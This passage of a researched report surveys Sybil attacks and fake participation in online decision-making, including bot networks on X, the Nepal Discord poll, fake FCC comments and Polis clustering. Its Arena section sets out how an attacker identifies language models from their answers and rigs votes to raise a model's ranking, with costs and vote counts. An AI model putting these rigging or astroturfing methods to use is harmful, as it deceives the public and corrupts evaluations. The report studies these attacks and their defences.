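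In August 2026 the activity moved to Sweden, where researchers eventually identified 8,505 accounts. *Nepaccounts Nederlandse verkiezingen duiken op bij buitenlandse stembusgangen* (Hartholt, 2026) summarises Alliance4Europe's later report on the network. The accounts follow divisive local accounts in large numbers and view their posts, so that X's recommendation system shows those posts to more people. They hardly need to post themselves, and need only a new name, picture and biography to move to another country. Some of the Swedish accounts used stolen photos of elderly women in hospital beds. Alliance4Europe says that X has removed fewer than 1% of the accounts researchers had identified earlier. Euronews' *Thousands of suspicious accounts followed Swedish political voices, researchers say* (2026) more cautiously calls the accounts "suspicious", which is fair, since outsiders can't prove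 who runs an account.

These accounts followed, viewed and sometimes posted, but the researchers did not observe them voting in X's polls, which are open to any account. In a poll with 50,000 genuine votes, 8,505 extra votes for the losing option would reverse a result of 58.5% to 41.5%.

*BlueSky botnet buster* (2026), by the Dutch group Post-X Society, describes a smaller study on Bluesky, a social network that lets people host accounts on their own servers. The group deliberately left a server open to anyone who wanted to register, and 223 fake accounts signed up in two months, with names made of a first name, a few letters and some digits. New registrations rose from about 7 a week in early September to 53 a week in November. The accounts posted nothing, but each followed about 36 others on average, often the same ones. These included an account posing as a Texas senator, another posing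 as the political commentator Ron Filipkowski, and a "recovery expert" who offered help to people whose accounts had been hacked. A few thousand followers make such an impostor more convincing. The group does not know whether the people behind the followed accounts paid for the followers, and it did not report any votes by the fake accounts.

### Rigging a leaderboard of AI models

The most detailed figures on rigged votes come from research on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site names the models only after the vote. Companies use a high rank for publicity, so they have a motive to cheat.

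Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a score ξ. The probability that voters prefer A to B is then

e^ξ(A) / (e^ξ(A) + e^ξ(B)),

and the site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. Visitors may vote as often as they like within certain limits, so one person who casts many votes is not necessarily carrying out a Sybil attack. The studies count rigged votes, meaning votes that someone casts to move a particular model whatever the quality of its answers, and not the accounts behind them.

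To rig votes on Arena, a leaderboard of AI models, an attacker must first work out which model wrote an answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that asking "Who are you?" identified every model they tested more than 90% of the time, but Arena discards votes when an answer contains a model's name. Simple statistics on word frequencies avoid that filter, and with well-chosen questions they identified most models with over 95% accuracy.

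The researchers then simulated an attacker on about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two, and otherwise moved on to the next question.

| Model | Change in rank | Votes it already had | Rigged votes needed | Questions the attacker must submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
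| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took rigged votes equal to less than 0.2% of the total. But the site had over a hundred models and chose pairs more or less at random, so the attacker had to submit 66 questions for every useful vote. That came to 206,000 questions, equal to about 12% of the number of votes in the file, and they would be much harder to hide than the rigged votes alone.

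Huang and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences, nearly all of it for training the programs that recognise the models. If the site limits how much each account can do, the attacker needs more accounts, and the rigging becomes a Sybil attack. With a limit of 100 questions per account, 206,000 questions would take 2,060 accounts. The site could also ignore any question that somebody has already used, which the researchers estimate would cost an attacker about $2.20 per question, or roughly $450,000 for the same attack.

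*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use the comparisons that Huang's attacker skips. The site fits all the scores together, so a vote between models B and C also shifts the position of the target model, A. If B ranks just above A, a vote for C over B brings A closer to overtaking B. In simulations on the same kind of voting records, 20,000 rigged votes, a little over 1% of the total, moved the target up about ten places when the attacker used every comparison. Voting only in comparisons that included the target moved it up about four. The method gained five or six places even when the target never appeared. When 100,000 votes from other users arrived at the same time, the gain shrank by only about one place.

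*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller public file of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Rigged votes equal to less than 2% of the total moved many models up two or three places, and rigged votes equal to 10% moved some by as many as 20. A simple strategy of voting for the target whenever it appears, and otherwise for the worse of the two models, raised models by up to 15 places. Models just below a cluster of rivals with slightly higher scores moved most easily, which helps to explain why the share of votes needed varies so much between studies.

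Fleisig and colleagues also tested two methods that need no dishonest votes. In the first, the attacker asks questions only on subjects or in languages that suit the target model, then votes sincerely. Adding comparisons in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. In the second, the attacker enters copies of a model that the target usually beats but its rivals often lose to. This is closer to entering fake candidates than to creating fake voters, and checking voters' identities would not stop it. Using both methods together moved one model up 45 places.

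The number of rigged votes needed grew roughly in line with the size of the file, so the share required stayed about the same, as it does in a yes-or-no vote. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so if 2% is enough there too, an attacker would need around 100,000 rigged votes.

All three studies simulated the rigging on past votes. Fleisig and colleagues say they left the live ranking alone for ethical reasons. Min and colleagues did test one step on Arena itself, where their program correctly recognised 328 of 360 answers from three models. Arena states in a note in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have manipulated the ranking to win bets on which model would come first, but the site's operators disputed this.

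*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an outside study, reports a different distortion of the live ranking. A few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. This helps a company even if every vote is genuine, because the highest of 27 noisy scores is likely to overstate the model's quality.

Huang and colleagues told Arena about the problem in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did a month later. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and some detection of malicious users. It then began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on 17 September 2025 the site added a filter that removes votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

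Huang and colleagues found that such filters could detect an attacker who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but not one who followed the public ranking in those cases. The site could publish a slightly altered ranking and look for users whose votes follow the errors, but everyone else would then see a less accurate ranking. Min and colleagues tried discarding individual votes that contradicted past results, but their best attacks still gained six or seven places under the strictest version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the data it releases, but Arena releases only a fraction of the votes, and outsiders cannot search the rest for rigging.

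### Ratings on Community Notes

In Community Notes, a system on X, volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. The system publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and gives a note less credit for support that raters' viewpoints already explain. A thousand helpful ratings from one political side may therefore count for less than a hundred from both.

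This makes it harder for a one-sided crowd to publish a note but easier for a small group to block one. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates raters who try to suppress helpful notes. Raters who coordinated against notes with a particular slant could suppress all of those notes while leaving others largely unaffected. This took between 5% and 20% of raters, depending on how polarised the other raters were and how strongly they favoured their own side.

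Under the σ/2 supermajority, fakes need to make up a third of all voters before they can block every change. Community Notes can be easier to block because a note needs visible agreement between opposing groups, and a few hostile raters who appear to be from one group can spoil it. X has a filter to remove unreliable raters, but it failed to identify the bad ones once their share was high enough. The filter relies largely on how often a rater's past ratings matched the final outcome, so a group large enough to decide outcomes will look reliable.

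The researchers generated both the raters and the notes, and built them to match the algorithm's assumptions. This makes the test fairly generous to the algorithm, since real ratings are unlikely to fit those assumptions as well. The 5% to 20% range therefore comes from simulated data and is not a measurement of X. The bad raters also don't have to be fake accounts. A few hundred real partisans who agree to rate the same way would have the same effect, and the system would have to stop them too.

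An attacker can also try to get a bad note published. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) summarises research showing that well-placed accounts can manipulate the system by pretending to agree across political lines. One person can fake this agreement by running some accounts with left-wing rating histories and others with right-wing ones.

*Needs More Ratings* reports that X has tightened its rating thresholds and, since late 2025, has used a second scoring model to publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has assessed them. It does not present these changes as responses to the simulation. The second model could help an attacker, because a handful of accounts make up a larger share of the ratings when a note needs fewer of them. The effect of the two changes on manipulation of the live system is unknown.

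### Duplicate identities in token votes and crowdfunding

Blockchains make every transaction public, so researchers can study voting there in more detail than on X. But they can see only wallets, not who owns them. *Concave is the New Linear* proved that splitting tokens across wallets defeats voting rules that favour small holders, but whether people actually do this has to be measured.

*New Online Communities* (2023) searched blockchain organisations' records of real votes for duplicate voters. A neural network learned how each wallet voted, and a second program grouped wallets with very similar histories. Treating the wallets in each group as duplicates reduced the size of the voting network by 2% to 5%. But two members who always follow the same adviser would look much like one member with two wallets.

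Where each token carries one vote, duplicate wallets do not change the totals. The study assumes they are still a threat because they can hide how much influence one person has. A member who sees forty wallets support a proposal may think it has broad backing when one investor owns all the tokens.

Crowdfunding gives people a stronger incentive to create duplicate accounts. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and similar projects, adds money from a shared pool to people's donations under a formula that favors projects with many donors. In the formula's basic form, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If one person donates $100, the project gets $100. If the same person splits it into 100 donations of $1 from different wallets, the project gets (100 × 1)² = $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. In practice the platform scales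 payments down to fit the available money, so fake donors also take money from other projects.

Gitcoin's main defence has been Passport, an identity system described in *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024). Users link at least one social media account and pay some tokens, and they can raise their identity score by locking up more of Gitcoin's own tokens. This makes each extra identity more expensive, but an attacker can buy both social media accounts and tokens. Gitcoin's published results for its eighteenth grant round, in 2023, already reflected Passport's checks, so the totals alone do not show how many fake donors tried to take part.

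Gitcoin has also tried to reduce the weight of donors who belong to the same social group. It first looked for public blockchain records of group membership, such as proof of attending a conference. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) reports that only about 20% of Gitcoin donors had published such records, too few to use. Gitcoin then grouped donors by the projects they supported. This method covers every donor, but an attacker can make wallets look unconnected by having each one give small amounts to a different mix of unrelated projects.

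### Why the true share of fakes stays uncertain

Each of these counts includes only the fakes that somebody noticed. To correct for the rest, researchers need a set of accounts they already know to be fake, and one way to get such a set is to buy it. Every year NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, buys fake engagement from commercial sellers for its own test posts and tracks what the platforms remove. In its sixth annual test, X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions that the centre had identified. Post-X Society also obtained a group of 223 known fakes from the open server, and Bluesky had already banned 167 of them (75%).

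The estimated number of fake accounts depends heavily on the share that the platform removes. If a platform has banned 1,000 fake accounts, there were about 1,330 in total if it catches 75% of fakes, 2,000 if it catches half, and 100,000 if it catches 1%. Alliance4Europe says X removed less than 1%.

These rates probably don't hold for every kind of fake account. Sellers deliver cheap accounts in bulk, and the accounts that found Post-X Society's server all followed the same naming pattern. If someone spent a year giving 40 accounts different friends and interests, those accounts would probably not show up in either test. The low removal rate on X may mean that X is slow to act on the reports, or that it reviewed the accounts and disagreed with the researchers.

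*Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) examined blockchain token giveaways, in which projects hand out free tokens and people open many wallets to claim more than one share. The strongest signs that wallets share an owner are that they carry out the same actions in the same order and pass tokens from one to the next. Without these signs, it is hard to be sure that an account belongs to a Sybil attacker, according to the study. Hop Protocol, one of these projects, invited the public to hunt for duplicates, and some later projects copied its list and disqualified the same wallets. Anyone wrongly accused in Hop's hunt lost out again, and the later projects' counts of duplicates repeated the same mistakes.

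Even an accurate estimate of the share of fake accounts is not enough to calculate the share of fake votes, which also depends on turnout. If 1% of a platform's accounts are fake and 10% of the genuine users vote in a poll, the fake accounts would cast about 9% of the votes if they all voted, or none if their owner used them only to sell followers.

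## Online votes and comment campaigns that reached public decisions

Researchers used stored records to test the attacks on rankings and token votes, so those attacks never changed a real decision. But officials have made real decisions after thousands or millions of accounts took part online. In four well-known cases, critics asked how many participants were genuine.

### The Discord poll in Nepal

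In September 2025, after the Nepali government blocked 26 social networks, young people marched in Kathmandu against the ban and corruption. Security forces killed 19 protesters on 8 September. Crowds set fire to parliament the next day, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army took charge of security and wanted somebody to negotiate with, but the protest had no leader. A protester quoted in Open's *Dissent is Digital* recalls that about 20 groups went to army headquarters, and that the army chief sent them to a hall to agree on a common agenda. Over the next few days, protesters used Discord to search for an interim prime minister.

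The main poll took place on the evening of 10 September. *From Streets to Discord* (Mulmi, 2025) puts the number of votes at 7,586, while The Daily Star's *Gen Z chose Nepal's new PM in Discord ahead of official announcement* cites a newspaper report of 7,713 in the final round. The two figures may be counts of the same poll taken at different times. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won with about half the votes, and President Ram Chandra Poudel appointed her prime minister on 12 September.

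The poll ran on Youths Against Corruption, a Discord server (a group of chat rooms that share a membership). The server belonged to Hami Nepal, a nonprofit that began as a relief effort after the 2015 earthquake. Gyawali (2026), in *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election*, counts 154,300 members, so about 5% of them voted. Chowdhury (2025), in *Leaderless and Logged In*, reports that the server grew from 5,000 to more than 35,000 participants while they were choosing the leader, which would make turnout about 22%. The lower figure may count only people who followed the live discussion.

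Many members lived outside Nepal. Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord* describes Nepalis around the world joining the poll, which its writer watched on a livestream. Activists from other countries had also joined Nepal's protest servers to learn tactics. It is hard to say which of these people counted as genuine voters. Chowdhury's interviewees pointed out that even 35,000 anonymous users could not represent a youth population of at least 12.5 million.

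The poll counted Discord accounts, and voters appeared under names such as "Ghost" and "Jalebi". Kiran Garimella, who studies online communication at Rutgers University, told Chowdhury that nobody could verify or audit the result. Internet addresses would not have shown who was in Nepal, because many people were evading the ban with VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Downloads of one VPN rose by 8,000% within days, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord*. The organisers ran a fact-checking channel, but it dealt with rumours, not voters. Members needed an invitation link, which one activist said they passed from person to person, but this can't have been much of a barrier on a server with over 100,000 members.

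No evidence of fake votes has come to light, but this is only weak reassurance because nobody audited the accounts. The Daily Dot reported that some participants warned of infiltration attempts. Many also dismissed calls to restore the monarchy as sabotage, but these suspicions were about posts, not votes.

An attacker would not have needed many accounts to change the result. If Karki had 50% of 7,586 votes and the runner-up had 30%, her lead was about 1,500 votes, or 1% of the accounts on the server. Allowing for 5% fakes, the supermajority rule would have required more than 52.5%, and she would probably have fallen short. But that rule keeps the status quo when no option passes, and Nepal had no prime minister at the time.

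Observers disagree about whether the poll decided the appointment. Chatham House's *Nepal's general election will test the political power of Gen Z* (2026) describes Karki as chosen on Discord, and according to the Elcano Royal Institute, the president and military leaders accepted the result as a legitimate way out of the crisis. Sankaran's *Sushila Karki* (2025) describes a consensus among the president, the army chief and protesters' representatives. *Reason* calls the vote a rushed chat about whom to suggest to the army.

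Garimella suspects that a core group of organisers had already settled on a respected, neutral figure and used Discord to "stage a public spectacle of ratification". A Nepali scholar of disinformation also told Chowdhury that Hami Nepal used the server to legitimise its choice. However, an activist who joined the discussion said Hami Nepal's members favoured Balendra Shah, the mayor of Kathmandu. Shah did not take the interim post but publicly endorsed Karki, which may have mattered as much as the poll.

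President Poudel held the legal power to appoint the prime minister. Under the 2015 constitution, Karki was ineligible because she was a former chief justice and not a member of parliament. Mulmi reports that Poudel invoked the "doctrine of necessity", the principle that an emergency can justify an otherwise illegal act. Fake votes could therefore have changed the protesters' nominee, but the president and the army could still have refused that person. Karki's appointment was also temporary. Nepal held a general election on 5 March 2026, for which more than 800,000 new voters had registered, and Shah's party won.

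### The gas-appliance rules in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have put a fee on new gas appliances, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace, and set rising sales targets for electric models. The agency estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. If fake comments decided the vote, they kept the existing rules in force.

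Anyone could email the board, which usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced them to CiviClick, a company that calls itself an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy.

The volume made the agency's staff suspicious, and its cybersecurity team tried to find out whether the named senders had written the emails or agreed to them. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the team contacted 172 people and five replied. Two said they had sent a comment, and three had no knowledge of one.

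Three denials out of five is 60%, but five replies are too few to support an estimate. Even if those five were typical of all the senders, the true share of fakes could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They may well not have been typical, since people whose names were misused have more reason to reply than people who sent a form letter and forgot about it. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

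Staff had other reasons to doubt the emails. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. This is weaker evidence than the denials, because a platform that forwards emails for its users might produce the same pattern even if the senders were real. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, which CiviClick had helped to produce, and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the emails.

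It is unclear whether AI wrote any of the California comments. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, confirmed that the company offers AI tools to personalise messages but denied using them in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was highly skeptical of the denial. Whether the senders consented matters more here, because a letter sent in the name of someone who never saw it is fake even if a person wrote it.

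Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, said in a sponsored article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections* in August 2025 that the platform "made the ultimate difference." After the newspaper began asking questions, he described the emails as one part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. He also said that the agency had explained the costs badly and that CiviClick had made it easy for residents to object. Clevinger said in the magazine that CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people from its database, so 20,000 messages would mean that about 4% of them responded.

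Neither account is good evidence of what influenced the board, because the first helps to sell a service and the second plays down a scandal. Klink did not say who had paid for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. The agency's spokeswoman would not comment on that. Government Technology quotes only one board member, Nithya Raman, who argued for the rules and said that no other rule the board had discussed would do as much for the air people breathe. Neither that article nor Takemura's gives a reason for any of the seven No votes. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, where opponents cited the cost of new appliances and strain on the power grid. In the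 weeks before the vote, the federal prosecutor for the region also threatened legal action against any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

The rules would have passed 7 to 5 if two of the seven members who voted against them had voted for them. The fake comments therefore changed the result only if they persuaded at least two members who would otherwise have voted for the rules. If 60% of the emails were fake, the board would still have received 8,000 genuine objections, far more than usual. If the volume of emails persuaded a member, the genuine ones alone might have done so too.

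In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the campaign. According to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026), nobody yet knew who had funded it or whose identities it had used without consent. By March no formal investigation had begun. That month, Nastri told the board that the agency was considering checking the comments more aggressively and creating a secure portal for future ones. The board had sent the rules back to a committee, with no date for another vote.

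### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, repealed rules that stopped internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them down or charging more for faster access to them. Because the rules were the status quo, the danger in this case was a forced change.

Anyone could comment on the FCC's 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, and campaigns could upload comments in bulk. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The law did not require it to verify who had sent them, and journalists and state officials did the checking. The day before the vote, 18 state attorneys general asked the FCC to wait until they had investigated, but it voted on schedule. *18 Attorneys General Cite Huge Amount of Fake Comments*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, announced a website where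 people could check whether somebody had commented in their name.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published the results of her investigation into the net neutrality comments in May 2021. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports her main finding that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Broadband for America, an industry-funded group, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of them against net neutrality, at about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour. The investigators could not identify the source of another 1.6 million in favour, many of which gave postal addresses outside the United States.

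The industry's campaign hired marketing companies that offer consumers discounts or free trials in return for personal details. The companies were supposed to ask people, as they signed up, whether they opposed the rules. Instead, they copied the names and addresses of people who had signed up for earlier offers. ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake* describes how one of them, Fluent, allegedly responded to complaints by fabricating the web pages on which people had supposedly agreed. Another contractor took names from a data breach. One comment used the name of a man who had died seven years earlier.

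Reporters found traces of the copying when they obtained the bulk-uploaded files and looked up samples of the email addresses on a website that lists known data breaches. In one group of 1.9 million comments, 94% of the addresses belonged to victims of a single breach, according to an account published by the Center for Public Integrity.

About 82% of the comments were fake, far above the one-third threshold at which no voting rule can be both safe and live. But the two sides' fakes largely cancelled out. Roughly 9.3 million supported the existing rules and 8.5 million supported repeal. Removing them all would have improved repeal's position by about 800,000 comments, so they did not give repeal a false lead. The industry used its 8.5 million fakes to stop the count from looking one-sided.

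Internal documents quoted by Law & Crime support this reading. The broadband group wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, and one executive wrote that Pai should be able to talk about the large number of comments on his side. Such cover is most useful to an official who has already made up his mind. James said the campaign had contributed to the end of the rules. The documents show what the industry hoped to achieve and what it paid, but not that any commissioner would have voted differently without the comments.

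Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million, slightly more than the campaign had cost. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud and concluded that they had not broken New York law. The three marketing companies had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns, which produced over a million comments to federal agencies and 3.5 million signatures on letters and petitions.

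### The petition for a second EU referendum

The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union on 23 June 2016. Within days, a petition on Parliament's website for a second referendum had more than 3.1 million signatures. Oliver Healey, a supporter of leaving, had started it a month earlier, when he expected his side to lose, and he complained that the other side had hijacked it. The petition could not overturn the referendum, but Parliament considers a debate on petitions that reach 100,000 signatures.

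As with the site's other petitions, a signer needed little more than an email address and a declaration. The site also seems to have had no protection against scripts that sign automatically, according to International Business Times UK's *EU referendum petition trolled by 4chan pranksters* (2016). On 26 June the House of Commons Petitions Committee announced an investigation and removed about 77,000 signatures (Fox News, 2016).

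Many of the removed signatures were listed as coming from places such as Vatican City, North Korea and Antarctica. A user of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for pranks, boasted of signing 33,000 times with a script that ran while the user showered. That would be 43% of the removed signatures, but the anonymous claim is weak evidence. The committee said that nobody had hacked the site, which is consistent with a Sybil attack.

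The fake signatures made no difference to the outcome. BreakingNews.ie reported that more than 3.1 million signatures remained after the removal, 31 times the number required. About 97% of those would also have had to be fake for the petition to fall short.

But the pranksters gave the petition's opponents a reason to dismiss it. *EU referendum petition* (Yeung, 2016) led with the removed signatures and the investigation, although more than 97% of the signatures remained after the check. The reports contain no evidence that the pranksters intended to discredit the petition.

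### Why case reports seldom show a reversed result

Investigators have documented fake participation well, but nobody has shown that it reversed a result in any of these cases. That would require knowing how many fakes each side had and how the decision depended on the count. New York's investigators had good figures for the fakes, but the FCC's commissioners did not have to follow the comments. In Nepal, the votes produced a winner, but nobody knows how many were fake, and the president was free to ignore them. Only the British petition had both a fixed threshold and an official count of removed signatures, and its total was never near the threshold.

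Officials' decisions also have many causes. An investigator can subtract fake votes from a total and announce a corrected result, but cannot make a similar correction to the decision of a board member who read some emails, sat through a hearing and received a legal threat from a federal prosecutor.

The cases that become public are probably not typical. According to Schneier on Security (2021), a blog by the security expert Bruce Schneier, investigators caught the net neutrality fakes because the attack was relatively crude, and AI can now produce large numbers of comments that seem genuine. The American campaigns were especially easy to expose because they used the names of real people, who could deny writing the comments. When an attacker votes from invented accounts, investigators have no such people to contact. Fakes are therefore more likely to be exposed in a comment campaign than in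 an anonymous poll, even if they make up the same share of both.

If the California agency had reached 100 randomly chosen commenters instead of five self-selected ones, it could have estimated the share of fakes to within about ten percentage points. It would still have had to ask the seven members who voted No whether the emails had changed their minds, and they might not know.

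## Online deliberation and citizens' assemblies

Some governments run online deliberations, in which participants react to one another's ideas and the organisers report the points of agreement to the decision-makers. Fake accounts can rarely be used to vote on the decision itself, but they can influence which ideas reach the decision-makers and how much support those ideas appear to have.

### How Polis scores agreement

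Polis is an open-source web application for consultations of this kind. The convener asks a question and usually supplies some opening statements. Participants see one short statement at a time, choose agree, disagree or pass, and can add their own statements. They can't reply to statements, which makes it harder to drag the conversation off topic.

The best-known user of the Polis software is vTaiwan, a consultation process that Taiwanese civic technologists set up after the Sunflower Movement, a wave of protests in 2014. In 2015 vTaiwan ran a conversation about regulating Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) report in *Polis* that close to 2,000 people took part. After moderators removed some statements and the software dropped everyone who had cast fewer than seven votes, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained. They fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against, but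 both groups supported fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers.

To find such groups, the software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. The software fills each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the rows differ most, to place each participant on a two-dimensional map. People with few votes would land near the centre, because averages fill most of their row, so the software moves them outward. Finally, it tries grouping the points by distance into two, three, four and five clusters, and keeps the number that separates them best.

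Polis then estimates how likely each group is to agree with each statement. If N members of group g voted on statement c and A of them agreed, the estimate is

P(g, c) = (1 + A)/(2 + N).

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted. The score for agreement across groups, which the developers call group-informed consensus, is the product of these estimates:

score(c) = ∏ P(g, c), over every group g.

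Polis's group-informed consensus score is highest when all the groups tend to agree with a statement, a rule meant to protect minorities. According to *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, a single small group united against a statement can keep that statement's score low even if every other group supports it unanimously. An attacker can exploit this by creating a small group of fake accounts that vote against the statement.

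### A fabricated opinion group

In an invented example, 196 genuine participants form two groups of 98, and all of them vote on a statement in favour of a bus lane. In one group 79 people agree, so the estimate is 80/100, or 0.8. In the other 69 agree, so the estimate is 70/100, or 0.7. The score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. An attacker then adds 18 fake accounts that all disagree, and the software puts them in a third group. That group's estimate is 1/20, or 0.05, and the score falls to 0.56 × 0.05 = 0.028.

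Overall support fell much less, from 75.5% of participants to 69.2%. Fake accounts make up 8.4% of the total, far below the third they would need to block every change under the σ/2 supermajority.

Conveners can use the score to rank statements, so the attacker also has to decide how the fake accounts vote on the other statements. If the fakes disagreed with everything, every score would fall by about the same factor and the ranking would not change. They do more damage by opposing the bus lane and supporting a rival statement that half of each genuine group likes, here one in favour of a car park.

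| Statement | Genuine group 1 | Genuine group 2 | Score without fakes | Fabricated group | Score with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lane | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.560 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| Car park | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.95 | 0.238 |

The difficult step is getting the software to treat the fakes as a separate group, because they must vote like each other and unlike everyone else on many statements. If they differ from everyone else on only one or two of the 98 statements, they will land among genuine participants on the map. If the software puts them in the second group, for example, that group's estimate falls from 0.70 to 70/118, or 0.59, and the score falls only to 0.47. In the Uber conversation, the second axis of the map accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so a fairly small block of accounts could perhaps have redrawn that axis, though that is a guess.

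Raising a statement's score requires a different kind of fake account, one that agrees with the statement but otherwise votes like the group that mostly opposes it, so that the software places it in that group. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other support a statement, its score is 0.16. Adding enough of these accounts to double the size of the opposing group raises the score to about 0.48.

The groups can shift even without an attacker. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected 271 Polis conversations and analysed 119 of them in detail. Each time votes arrive, Polis starts from its previous clusters instead of from scratch. When Gelauff recalculated the clusters from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, says that principal component analysis was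 not designed for agree-or-disagree data and questions whether this way of clustering suits deliberation. Every group has something close to a veto over a statement's score, so the score can rise or fall sharply just because the software drew the groups differently.

### Statements that few people see

Participants cannot choose which statement they see next. The software picks one at random, giving more weight to statements that are new, that separate the groups or that people agree with, and less to those that people pass on. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with has 121 times the weight of one that everyone disagreed with, if the two are otherwise alike. By the same formula, a statement with ten passes has 1/121 of the weight of one with ten disagreements.

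Ten fake accounts that reach a statement early can therefore come close to hiding it from genuine supporters, who would hardly ever get the chance to vote for it. The extra weight for new statements helps the fake accounts find it.

This weakness matters more when participants see only a small share of the statements. In 64 of Gelauff's conversations, the median participant responded to only 15% of the available statements, so the weights largely determined which statements people saw. In another 48, most of which had few statements, the figure was 93%, and nearly everyone would have seen a statement even if its weight had been lowered. A software bug also removed the weakness from March 2025 to July 2026 by giving all statements equal weight.

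Fake accounts could also submit statements. Of the 115 conversations with a known moderation setting, 56 showed new statements without waiting for a moderator's approval. When Gelauff compared conversations, those with 10% more statements had only about 2% more votes per participant. If the same held within a single conversation, an attacker who doubled the number of statements would reduce the votes on each genuine statement by more than 40%.

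### Who can vote on Polis

By default, participants can vote on Polis without logging in, and the site recognises them by a cookie, a small file on their device. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges in *Identity* that someone who uses a private browser window could vote an unlimited number of times. Conveners can make this harder by requiring a Facebook or Twitter login, sending single-use links to the people on a list, or connecting Polis to an existing membership system.

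The median participant in Gelauff's data cast 28 votes in about four minutes. At that speed, one person could cast the minimum of seven votes from each of 18 private browser windows in under 20 minutes. Voting on a particular statement would usually take longer, because the attacker would have to click through others until it appeared.

The median conversation had 332 participants, and some had far fewer. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation in which 104 people had voted on Polis by 17 December 2024. The consultation's report identified five opinion groups, with an average of about 21 people each, only slightly more than the 18 fakes in the illustration. Three days later, 44 self-selected participants met in Taipei for a discussion guided by the online results, so fake votes could have changed what they talked about.

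Gelauff excluded two of the 271 conversations (less than 1%) from the analysis because of concerns about the integrity of the votes. That share covers only tampering that leaves visible signs. Someone who returns on a second device counts as a new participant, so the records do not distinguish a careful attacker from ordinary visitors.

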